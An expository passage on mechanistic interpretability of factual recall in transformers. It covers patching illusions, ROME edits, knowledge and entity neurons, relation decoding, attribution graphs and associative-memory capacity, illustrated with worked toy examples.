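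As a made-up example, suppose an MLP layer's internal activation is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Brandenburg Gate. The first number differs between the landmarks, but the layer's output matrix uses only the second, where a negative value would favour "Germany". Since the second number is zero for both landmarks, this layer doesn't help tell them apart.

Patching the Eiffel Tower run along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, using the value from the Brandenburg Gate run, changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1) and shifts the answer towards "Germany". The diagonal mixes a number that tracks the landmark with one that affects the output, so the patch creates a connection between them that the model lacks. Copying the whole vector from the Brandenburg Gate run would give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

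Editing the weights can make the same change permanent. In the example, the output matrix is the row (0, 1). Changing it to (−1, 1) makes the layer output −1 for the Eiffel Tower, just as the patch did. The edit works by making the matrix use a number that it previously multiplied by 0, even though the matrix stored nothing about France or Germany before.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that any patch along a single direction in an MLP layer's internal activations can be matched by a rank-one edit to W, the matrix that maps those activations to the layer's output. Let h₁ be the activation in the run being patched, h₂ the activation in the other run, and u a direction of length one. The patch adds cu to h₁, where c = uᵀ(h₂ − h₁), which changes the layer's output by cWu. Adding the rank-one matrix (Wu)bᵀ to W changes the output by the same amount if bᵀh₁ = c. Many choices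 of b satisfy this, and the paper uses the one that minimizes the variance of what the edit adds on other inputs. Unlike a patch, an edit applies at every token, but replacing the patches with these edits made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

If an illusory patch exists in some layer, an equivalent edit exists there too. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little effect. The equivalence doesn't show that any particular ROME edit corresponds to an illusory patch, because it also holds for patches along directions the model really uses.

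Causal tracing is less prone to this illusion because it restores whole vectors that the model produced on the original prompt. Researchers who patch a single direction can check for the illusion by patching the whole component too. If that has no effect, as in the example, the direction probably does not show how the model normally gets its answer.

### Knowledge neurons

A narrower localization claim is that a few neurons hold each fact. Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" in 2022 and argued that a fact can be traced to between two and five of them. Their method scales a neuron's activation up from zero to its normal value, and adds up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds along the way. For a neuron with normal activation w, the score is

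score = w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

where P is the probability of the answer as a function of the neuron's activation and P′ is its rate of change. Neurons that score highly on many prompts for the same fact are taken to be its knowledge neurons.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. From a standard test set, they took sentences in which a word such as "this" or "these" has to agree with a noun, and searched BERT, an early language model, for the neurons responsible. The same neuron appeared for every word pair with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93 percent of the pairs with "this" and 75 percent of the pairs with "that". By the method's own measures, grammar was about as localized as facts, and in the same upper layers.

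This shows that finding a few high-scoring neurons is not enough to identify something as factual knowledge. MLPs could still store facts alongside grammar in the same layers. When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, both "these" and "scattered" became less likely. "Scattered" doesn't require a plural noun, as in "scattered rioting", so the neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together and not only a grammatical rule.

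The neurons also had too little influence to account for the answers. Switching them off changed the model's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, Yao and colleagues found that editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.7 to 47.9 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. If changing the neurons usually leaves the answer intact, other components must be contributing to it.

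ROME does much better on this score, so Niu and colleagues tested whether its edits have the consequences expected from a change in knowledge. They edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist", but it still produced "dentist" when the prompt used "tooth pain". They also edited the model to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued a sentence starting with "Ottawa" by describing Ottawa as the capital of Canada. On larger sets of facts, ROME changed the target answer at least 96 percent of the time in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but did much worse on synonyms and reversed statements.

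The failure with "tooth pain" counts against the edit more than the failed reversal does. As the previous section described, models often can't reverse facts they learned through ordinary training. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits also work in one direction only, so the reverse needs another edit. A failed reversal therefore doesn't show that the edit missed the place where the model stores the forward fact. With "tooth pain", the meaning and the direction of the question stay the same, so the failure suggests that the edit is tied to a particular name for the subject.

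Edits also often fail to affect related facts. Yao and colleagues found that editing methods succeeded about 90 percent of the time on rephrased prompts but only about 50 percent of the time on questions that require a further inference. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should answer "Italy" when asked for the country. If it still answers "France", it may have stored the country separately from the city, or the edit may have produced "Rome" without changing whatever the model uses to infer the country. We can't determine which of these happened from the fact that the edit changed the city.

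Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the edits change associations narrower than a person's knowledge of the same fact. Whether such an association counts as knowledge depends partly on how much consistency the word requires. Under the definition used here, a model stores the fact if it reliably produces "France".

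### Neurons that respond to an entity

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for localization to single neurons. They looked for neurons that respond to a particular person, place or other entity, regardless of which fact about it the prompt asks for. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

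They searched using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". For each MLP neuron, they measured activation at the last token of the name, relative to the neuron's usual activation on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by the square of the mean of this value across prompts divided by its standard deviation, which favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. They took the top neuron as the candidate for that entity.

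They applied this to 200 popular entities in seven models. The results were clearest in the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. For 99 percent of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found the largest MLP effects in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL.

To test whether the neurons mattered, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by negative numbers. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced a normalized score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12 and barely changed the score for Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 showed an effect specific to their entity without disrupting the model generally. But multiplying by −3 removes a neuron's contribution and also adds three times its opposite, which could push the model away from "Obama" even if it could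 have recalled the facts without the neuron. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the neuron is necessary than the same result from setting its activation to zero would be.

Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating a neuron could replace the name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities and then activated the Obama neuron. They did this for 109 questions where the right answer was among the model's top five predictions when the prompt included the name. With the right neuron active, the answer was in the top five 63.3 percent of the time. With only the average vector, or with a neuron for a different entity, this fell to 1.8 percent. The wrong-neuron result shows that strongly activating any entity neuron isn't enough. The 63.3 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, as they acknowledge, because they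 chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity.

Most of these neurons don't seem to depend on one form of the name, unlike the ROME edit for "toothache". Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several languages. For 190 of the 200 entities, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B stayed the same after instruction training.

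Other models gave much weaker results. The table shows the number of neurons that passed the suppression test and the number of corresponding entities for which activating up to five neurons restored recall.

| Model | Passed suppression test (of 200) | Recall restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

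In the last four models, different forms of a name led to the same neuron only 30 to 50 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family as Qwen2.5, again had candidate neurons in early layers, but their causal effects were less clear. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data may be responsible. The search also favours single neurons by design, so it could miss entities that a model represents with a group of neurons.

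### Does the neuron store the country?

The Eiffel Tower is not among the 200 entities, but suppose it had such a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, and activating that neuron after "Which country is X in?" made the model answer "France". The neuron might store the country, or it might only identify X as the Eiffel Tower for later layers, which then supply the country.

The second possibility fits the evidence better. The search selects neurons that respond the same way whichever attribute the prompt mentions, and activating one can restore answers to different questions about the same entity. A neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, scaled up or down. That direction could in principle contain many separate facts about the tower, but a direction that identifies the tower would also restore the answers if later layers can use it to retrieve the facts. Yona and colleagues describe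 the neurons as access points to facts distributed elsewhere in the model.

Their map of the 200 entities gives another reason for doubt. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the neurons were measured at the end of the name. For these entities, at least, the neuron can't be what distinguishes the city from the football club, or Helen from Troy. Other components must supply the distinction and the facts that depend on it.

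To test the two possibilities more directly, one could activate the Eiffel Tower neuron at "X" but replace the later MLP outputs at that position with their average over many landmarks. If the model still answered "France", the neuron's output would probably already encode the country, or enough information for attention to recover it. If the model named a different country, the later MLPs would be the more likely source of "France".

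The model needs some weights to recognize the Eiffel Tower and others to produce "France" from that recognition. Damage to either set could remove the answer, but only damage to the first should affect all the model's answers about the tower. If the localization standard counted only the entity neuron as the place where the fact is stored, it would leave out the link between subject and object, which distinguishes this fact from others about the tower.

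### From a causal handle to an explanation

Localization can identify a component that an experimenter can change to affect the answer predictably. The better interventions are also selective. ROME mostly leaves similar subjects unchanged, and suppressing the Obama neuron barely affects facts about Trump. Such results show more than a correlation between some activation and the word "France", and they are enough for some practical purposes, such as correcting a single error.

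A researcher can use a handle without knowing how the model encodes the fact. In ROME, an optimization procedure finds v\* by trying vectors until the model outputs "Rome". The researcher doesn't need to know which features of v\* represent Rome, or why the original output Wk\* led to "Paris". Yona and colleagues can make the model recall facts about Obama without being able to read those facts from the neuron's weights.

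The location also doesn't explain how the model uses what is stored there. A perfect map of where the model stores facts about the tower would not show how it selects the country from among them, and Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that such a map might hold for only one question format. Someone who accepts the localization standard can reply that these are further questions about recall, and that localization was only meant to identify where the fact is stored.

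## Does describing the steps of recall explain it?

To meet the algorithmic standard, an explanation must give the steps that take the model from the vector at "Tower" to the word "France" at the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues gave the best-known account of these steps in a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

### Three steps from subject to answer

In the account outlined in the first section, early MLP layers enrich the vector at "Tower", the relation propagates to the last position, and attention heads in later layers extract "France".

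To find out when information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues stopped that position from attending to chosen earlier tokens. They set the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer would get through in the next. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35 to 45 percent and did the most damage in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

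To test enrichment, they converted the vector at the last subject token into vocabulary scores, as the model does after its final layer, and looked at the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at that position cut the share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 percent. The measure is rough, since a word can appear in an article about the subject without being a fact about it. Converting vectors into vocabulary scores is also only an approximation, especially in early layers.

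To test extraction, they converted each attention layer's output at the last position into vocabulary scores and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer passed this check for 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. When an attention layer passed, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than copy whatever ranks highest at "Tower".

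The roles of MLP and attention layers are less distinct than in the three-step description. Geva and colleagues converted the weights of each attention head into a table of which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. For 30.2 percent of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, some head's table listed the answer among the top ten entries for a token in the subject's name. Such a head could store part of the link between the tower and France as well as transmit it. The balance between the two layer types may also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual associations are concentrated in early MLP layers in GPT-style models but more in attention layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

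### Reading the country from the vector at "Tower"

The three-step account names extraction but doesn't describe the function that turns the vector at "Tower" into "France". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a linear formula can approximate it. For a given relation, the formula is

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and LRE(s) approximates the final vector from which the model predicts its answer. The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation "is in the country of" and are the same for every landmark. The matrix W measures how the final vector responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight example landmarks. The vector b is the average of the final vector minus Ws. The number β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for W's tendency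 to underestimate the response.

Hernandez and colleagues tried this on 47 relations, including the one that links landmarks to countries, using only facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48 percent of the relations, the formula reproduced the model's top prediction for most subjects. For country capitals, it matched the model's prediction about 85 percent of the time. For company chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The model must recall those facts in a way the formula doesn't capture.

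A formula could predict the answer without resembling what the model does. Hernandez and colleagues therefore ran it in reverse to calculate what change to s should turn one answer into another:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o is the final vector for the original answer and o′ the one for the new answer. (In practice, they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions in W.) When they added Δs to the subject's vector, the model gave the new answer 81 percent of the time, averaged over relations.

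The formula can also show that enrichment succeeded when the model's answer was wrong. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2 percent of the time, while applying the formula to the vector at the last mention of the subject gave it 54 percent of the time. In many of these cases, the model had apparently retrieved the fact but not used it.

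In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why the formula works for some relations and not others. They found a similar spread in the more recent OLMo-3-7B, where the formula's success ranged from 87.5 percent for capitals to 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They then estimated what a subject's vector makes the model ready to output after a neutral prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is known for", and checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer for each relation. The ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success across 28 relations, even though the estimate used no information about the relation.

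This suggests that a linear formula works mainly when enrichment has already made the answer prominent. If so, extraction looks simple partly because the MLP layers did the difficult part first. The formula also works better when there are few possible answers, as with the continents of landmarks, where it did better than the ranking predicted. A high success rate for "is on the continent of" would therefore be weaker evidence of a correct account than the same rate for countries.

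### Several mechanisms that add up

In the three-step account, the relation acts as a query that selects one attribute of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that recall is less selective and depends on several mechanisms whose effects add up. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a small set of handwritten prompts.

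Chughtai and colleagues use direct logit attribution, which multiplies a single head's output by the model's final vocabulary matrix to get the head's direct contribution to each word's logit. They also split each head's contribution according to the token it came from.

They found that some heads, called "subject heads", read mostly from the subject and raise the logits of its attributes even when the prompt is about a different attribute. For example, one raises the logit of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". "Relation heads" read mostly from the words for the relation. When the prompt is about which country a landmark is in, they raise the logits of many countries at once, largely regardless of the landmark. "Mixed heads" do both. MLP layers at the last position also raise the logits of many countries, without favouring the right one.

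The table shows how such contributions could produce "France". The numbers are invented.

| Mechanism | France | Italy | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers at "of" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total logit | 9 | 6 | 5 |

If these were the only three words, the softmax function would give "France" a probability of about 94 percent. The subject heads alone would score "Paris" highest, and the relation heads alone would score "Italy" highest. "France" has the highest combined score because it is the only word whose score both groups raise.

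Removing the relation heads from this example leaves "France" ahead, with 7 against 5 for "Paris". An experimenter who removed only these heads might conclude that they play no part in the answer. But removing the MLP layers as well produces a tie between "France" and "Paris" at 5. Patching between the Eiffel Tower and Brandenburg Gate prompts would also miss the relation heads, because these heads behave much the same in both prompts. Chughtai and colleagues criticize earlier circuit research for this kind of omission. Researchers who study only how a model chooses between two names, for instance, can overlook how it determines that the answer should be a name.

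The two accounts differ on whether the relation changes what the heads take from the subject. If extraction is selective, the heads that read from "Tower" should switch from "France" to "Paris" when the prompt asks for a city instead of a country. If recall is additive, they should raise the scores of both words in both prompts, and other components should determine which word wins. The misfiring "basketball" head fits the additive account. Geva and colleagues found fewer successful extractions when they blocked the relation, but they measured the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so the success rate could have fallen simply because relation heads stopped raising the scores of the right kind of word.

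The model may well do both. Chughtai and colleagues note that the relation sometimes affects how strongly a subject head attends to the subject, and they report preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects, such as the effect of a head whose output matters only because a later MLP layer uses it.

An account at this level can still explain behaviour that a list of locations can't. The heads that take "France" from the vector at "Tower" work in only one direction, so strengthening them doesn't help the model get from "France" to "Eiffel Tower". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the reversal curse, though they regard their evidence as indirect.

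### When the relation and the subject take effect

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested the order of the steps more directly in four models with roughly three to eight billion parameters. He copied the whole vector at the last position from a source prompt into a receiving prompt, at every second layer. In one experiment, the source prompt was about the language of France and the receiving prompt was about its capital, so an output of "French" meant that the copied vector had changed the relation. In another, both prompts were about capitals, but the source prompt named Japan instead of France, so an output of "Tokyo" meant that the vector had changed the subject.

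Agarwal counted a type of transfer as established once it succeeded more than 40 percent of the time at two consecutive tested layers. Relation transfer reached this point 10 to 16 layers before subject transfer, a gap of 31 to 44 percent of the model's depth. Raising the threshold to 50 percent shrank the gap to between 4 and 10 layers, but relation transfer still came first in all four models.

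Agarwal copied a vector from "the language of Japan" into "the capital of France". At the most effective layer, the models output "French" 79 to 86 percent of the time and "Japanese" at most 11 percent. In the middle layers, then, the copied vector carried the relation "language of" without the answer "Japanese". By analogy, copying a middle-layer vector from "The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of" into the Eiffel Tower prompt should produce "Paris", while copying a late-layer vector should produce "Berlin".

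In early and middle layers, copying the vector at the subject's own position changed the answer 90 to 100 percent of the time, while copying the vector at the last position almost never did. In late layers, this pattern reversed. The subject's late effect therefore doesn't mean that the model looks up the subject late. These results support the order that Geva and colleagues proposed and extend it to tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses, but they don't identify the components that move the information.

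They also don't show whether recall is selective or additive. "French" could appear because the new relation changed what the heads took from "France", or because the heads already took both "French" and "Paris" and the new relation made languages more likely. Measuring what each head contributes after such a copy would help distinguish these explanations.

### Tracing the steps through features

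Experiments on whole layers or heads can miss separate steps inside one component. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to trace these smaller steps by replacing a model's MLP layers with a more readable transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can add to the outputs of all later MLP layers. The researchers then build an attribution graph for a particular prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and each edge shows how strongly one node contributes to another.

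*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to output the name of a capital. The two paths meet at features that make "Austin" more likely.

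Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

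The graph shows separate contributions from the subject and the relation, which fits the additive account. But these contributions combine at intermediate features as well as in the final logits, so a table of direct contributions like the one above would leave out part of the process.

When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement for a small 18-layer model by itself, its top prediction matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. To study a particular prompt, they add an error term wherever the replacement's MLP output differs from the original's, and hold the attention weights and normalization factors at the values they have in the original. These corrections make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, however badly the features describe the model, so the match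 is not evidence that the resulting graph describes the model well.

The error terms have no incoming edges, so if one of them supplied much of the activation of the "France" features, the graph would not show where that contribution came from. The graph also does not explain why the last position attends to "Tower", because the attention weights are fixed. The researchers then prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples come from these successes.

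A graph for the Eiffel Tower prompt might contain an edge from "Eiffel Tower" features to "France" features. The strength of such an edge is

A = a × w

where a is the activation of the first feature and w is the strength of the connection between the two. The edge makes the recalled association visible as a number. However, w comes from the transcoder's weights together with the attention weights fixed for this prompt. It measures a link in the replacement, and intervention experiments have to show whether the original model has the same link.

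### Is the lookup an acceptable step?

In all these accounts, the model goes from representing the Eiffel Tower to representing its attributes, usually through MLP layers. Geva and colleagues call this step enrichment, and in an attribution graph it would be the edge to "France". The linear formula and the additive account both start from a vector that the MLP layers have already enriched. Is it enough to say that the MLP layers supply the attribute?

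A programmer would accept a similar step. If a program contains the line `country["Eiffel Tower"]`, the programmer can explain how it prints "France" without describing how the computer stores dictionaries. The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction between the algorithm a system follows and its physical implementation. On this view, the steps of recall belong to the algorithm, and the matrix multiplications inside the MLP layers only implement one of them.

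The content of the fact supports this view because it is arbitrary. Nothing about the name "Eiffel Tower" logically requires the tower to be in France, and a different history could have put it elsewhere. A model can calculate the sum of two numbers by a general rule, but it has to store an arbitrary association in some form. So there may be no algorithm inside the lookup to find.

Beckmann argues that retrieval is a basic operation of neural networks. Multiplying an input vector by a weight matrix scales each row of the matrix by the corresponding input number and adds the rows together, so the row for an "Eiffel Tower" input can hold the tower's attributes.

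But Beckmann acknowledges that the same multiplication can also be read as combining many inputs to detect a pattern. "In France" could become active because one feature identifies the tower, or because several weaker cues, such as a French-sounding name, add up. To distinguish these cases, he proposes a ratio for each output feature k:

CR = max |wᵢₖ| / Σ |wᵢₖ|

This measure divides the largest weight leading into the feature by the sum of all the weights leading into it, ignoring signs. If the "in France" feature received a weight of 8 from "Eiffel Tower" and 1 each from two other features, the ratio would be 0.8, which suggests retrieval. With four weights of 2, it would be 0.25, which suggests combination. Beckmann presents this as a proposal for researchers to test. The measure has a problem when many facts share an answer. If thousands of places in France each had their own feature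 with an equal weight into "in France", the ratio would be close to zero even though every link was a simple lookup.

The dictionary comparison also assumes guarantees that MLP layers don't provide. A dictionary returns the stored value for an exact key and reports an error if the key is missing. An MLP layer returns some vector for any input, including one that represents an invented tower. As a result, a model can give confident answers about people who don't exist, as GPT-2 XL does. The lookup may also lack clear boundaries within the model. Geva and colleagues switched off ten layers at once to disrupt enrichment, and found part of the association in attention heads.

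An even more important difference is that a programmer can read the dictionary. If the program prints "Germany" for the Eiffel Tower, the programmer can look up the entry and see the mistake. A researcher who treats a language model's lookup as a basic step usually knows that the MLP layers matter but can't read the entry from them. Researchers have tried to find out how the lookup works for athletes and their sports.

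An explanation of how models recall facts in general can reasonably treat the lookup as a basic step, because that explanation concerns what happens before and after any lookup. But when the goal is to explain one stored fact, treating the lookup as a basic step leaves out most of what needs explaining, because the lookup contains nearly everything specific to that fact.

A weaker requirement is to specify the lookup's behaviour without deriving it from the weights. Researchers could feed the MLP layers the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", "la tour Eiffel", a misspelling, the replica in Las Vegas and an invented tower with a French name, and measure how strongly each output favours "France". If the results followed a simple rule that also predicted the output for new names, researchers would have something closer to the guarantee that lets programmers use a dictionary without knowing how it works.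 If the output depended on the exact name or the surrounding words in ways that no simple rule captured, the lookup would need an explanation of its own.

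## What does deriving a fact from the weights look like where it can be done?

Researchers can derive answers from the weights, as the weight-derivation standard requires, when a memory is small or regular enough that they know what every weight does. Some of these memories are trained and others are designed by hand.

### A memory with two weights

This example uses made-up numbers and the linear associative memory from the first section. The memory stores the countries of three landmarks. Each landmark has a key of two numbers and a value of +1 for France or −1 for Italy.

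| Landmark | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | +1 |
| Louvre | (0.8, 0.6) | +1 |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | −1 |

The weights are the sum of each value times its key:

W = (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6) − (0, 1) = (1.8, −0.4)

To look up a landmark, the memory multiplies each weight by the matching number in the key and adds the results. A positive score means France and a negative one means Italy. The Eiffel Tower scores 1.8, the Louvre scores 1.2 and the Colosseum scores −0.4, so all three answers are right.

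We can trace each score back to the facts that went into the weights. Call the result of multiplying two keys in this way their overlap. A key's overlap with itself is 1 here, so the score of landmark i is

score(i) = vᵢ + Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other landmarks j. The term vᵢ is the signal, and the sum is the cross-talk. For the Eiffel Tower, the signal is 1, the Louvre adds 0.8 because its key is similar, and the Colosseum adds nothing. For the Colosseum, the signal is −1, but the Louvre pushes the score back up by 0.6.

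This derivation is complete, but the Eiffel Tower fact is not a separable part of the weights. If we delete the tower's term, the weights become (0.8, −0.4) and the tower still scores 0.8. The answer stays "France" because the Louvre is in France and has a similar key. Under the definition used here, the memory still stores the fact, even though nothing about the Eiffel Tower went into the remaining weights.

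We also can't tell from the weights which facts were stored. Suppose we leave out the Louvre and store the Eiffel Tower with a strength of 1.8 and the Colosseum with a strength of 0.4. The weights are again (1.8, −0.4), and the memory again puts the Louvre in France, this time by generalizing from the tower. The same argument from the weights explains the Louvre's score of 1.2 whether or not anyone stored that fact.

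### How many facts fit

In a memory whose keys have d numbers, at most d landmarks can have keys that don't overlap. Suppose we add the Leaning Tower of Pisa with the key (0.8, −0.6). The weights become (1, 0.2), and the memory puts both the Colosseum and the Leaning Tower in France. No other pair of weights would work, because the first weight has to be positive for the Eiffel Tower and the second negative for the Colosseum, and any such pair gives the Leaning Tower a positive score, which puts it in France.

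*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) considers N associations whose keys and answers are random vectors of length one, each with d numbers. If no two keys share an answer, the sum of value-times-key matrices almost certainly gets every association right, provided that d² exceeds N by a factor that grows only as a power of log N. The matrix has d² weights, so its capacity is nearly proportional to its size. With d = 1,000, keys at right angles would allow only 1,000 associations, while the limit for random keys scales roughly with the number of weights, which is a million.

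Our example violates the condition that no two keys share an answer, since the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in France. Nichani and colleagues note that without this condition, the capacity of a single matrix may be as low as d.

An MLP can reduce cross-talk with its nonlinear step. In the four-landmark example, it is enough to square each overlap before multiplying by the value and adding:

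| Landmark | Right answer | Score with plain overlaps | Score with squared overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | France (positive) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Louvre | France (positive) | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| Colosseum | Italy (negative) | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Leaning Tower | Italy (negative) | 0.68 | −0.64 |

Squaring leaves an overlap of 1 unchanged but reduces 0.8 to 0.64 and 0.6 to 0.36. The MLP that Nichani and colleagues construct uses the same principle with higher powers. They prove that it can store a number of associations nearly proportional to md, where m is the number of neurons.

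To check these predictions, they trained single matrices and MLPs on simple associations and recorded the most each could store with at least 99 percent accuracy. Capacity grew with d² for the matrices and with md for the MLPs, apart from a logarithmic factor. This confirms the predicted capacity but doesn't show that the trained weights are sums of the kind used in the proof.

Nichani and colleagues also study a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They prove that it can store the facts in either of two places. In one construction, the attention heads store all the facts, and contributions from the subject and the relation add up to the answer, as in the additive account by Chughtai and colleagues. This works because the construction assumes that different relations never share an answer. In the other construction, the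 heads only copy the subject and relation, and the MLP maps their sum to "France".

Nichani and colleagues trained transformers on this task. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, models with fewer MLP weights still reached nearly perfect accuracy if they had more attention weights, so where these models store a fact depends partly on how many weights each part has.

### When a fact has a neuron of its own

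The squared memory above could have one neuron per landmark. Each neuron would square the overlap between the input and its landmark's key, and the output would add the values for the two French landmarks and subtract those for the two Italian ones. Switching off the Eiffel Tower's neuron would reduce the tower's score from 1 to 0, leaving France and Italy tied.

But for an input (x, y), the four squares add up to

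score = x² + 1.92xy − y²

and two neurons are enough to compute this:

score ≈ 1.39(0.93x + 0.37y)² − 1.39(0.37x − 0.93y)²

Neither neuron corresponds to a landmark. The two versions give the same score for every possible input, apart from rounding, so no test of inputs and outputs could show which one has an Eiffel Tower neuron.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs a memory in which facts have their own neurons. The vectors for subjects, relations and answers are all at right angles to one another. For the Eiffel Tower and France, one neuron responds to the sum of the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" and "in country", squares the result and writes "France". A second neuron recovers the relation from the subject and answer, and a third recovers the subject from the relation and answer.

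Given "Eiffel Tower" and "in country", the first neuron matches both vectors, so it gives "France" a score of 2² = 4. Neurons that match only one of the vectors produce 1, and no other answer scores more than 2. The same argument works for every fact in the memory. If we delete the first neuron, the score for "France" drops to zero, so in this case we also learn from the derivation where the fact is stored.

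This argument works only if no two subjects share an answer for the same relation. If ten of the landmarks were in Italy, each would add 1 to the score for "Italy" whenever the prompt asked for a country, and "Italy" would outscore "France" for the Eiffel Tower.

Separate neurons also take up a lot of space, because the memory needs three for every pair of subject and answer, including pairs that no relation links. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, it needs three million neurons. Huang and colleagues note that a memory with overlapping vectors needs a number of weights nearly proportional to the number of facts. Pressure to store many facts in few weights therefore favors mixing them.

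### MLPs built from a list of facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculate the weights of an MLP from a list of facts, without training. They use a gated MLP, which multiplies the input by each of two matrices, applies a nonlinear function to one of the results, and then multiplies the two results together number by number. The method has three steps.

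1. Give each answer a short code by compressing a suitable output vector with a random matrix. The length of the code only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers.
2. Choose one of the two input matrices at random. Then solve a system of linear equations for the other, so that each subject's key produces the code for its answer.
3. Use the random matrix from the first step to expand the code into an output vector that gives the right answer the highest score.

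This works for almost any set of keys, and for any answers that an output vector can single out. The number of weights required is proportional to

(number of facts) × log(number of answers) / ρ²

where ρ measures how easily an output vector can favour one answer over the others. When the answers are well spread out, this grows at the slowest rate that information theory allows. Choosing one of 200 countries takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so no method can store a long list of arbitrary landmark locations in much less than 7.6 bits each.

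Such an MLP maps the Eiffel Tower to "France" because its weights satisfy a group of equations in the second step that require the tower's key to produce the code for France. But the same weights must also satisfy the equations for all the other facts, so there is generally no separate part of the matrix that stores the Eiffel Tower fact and that we could remove.

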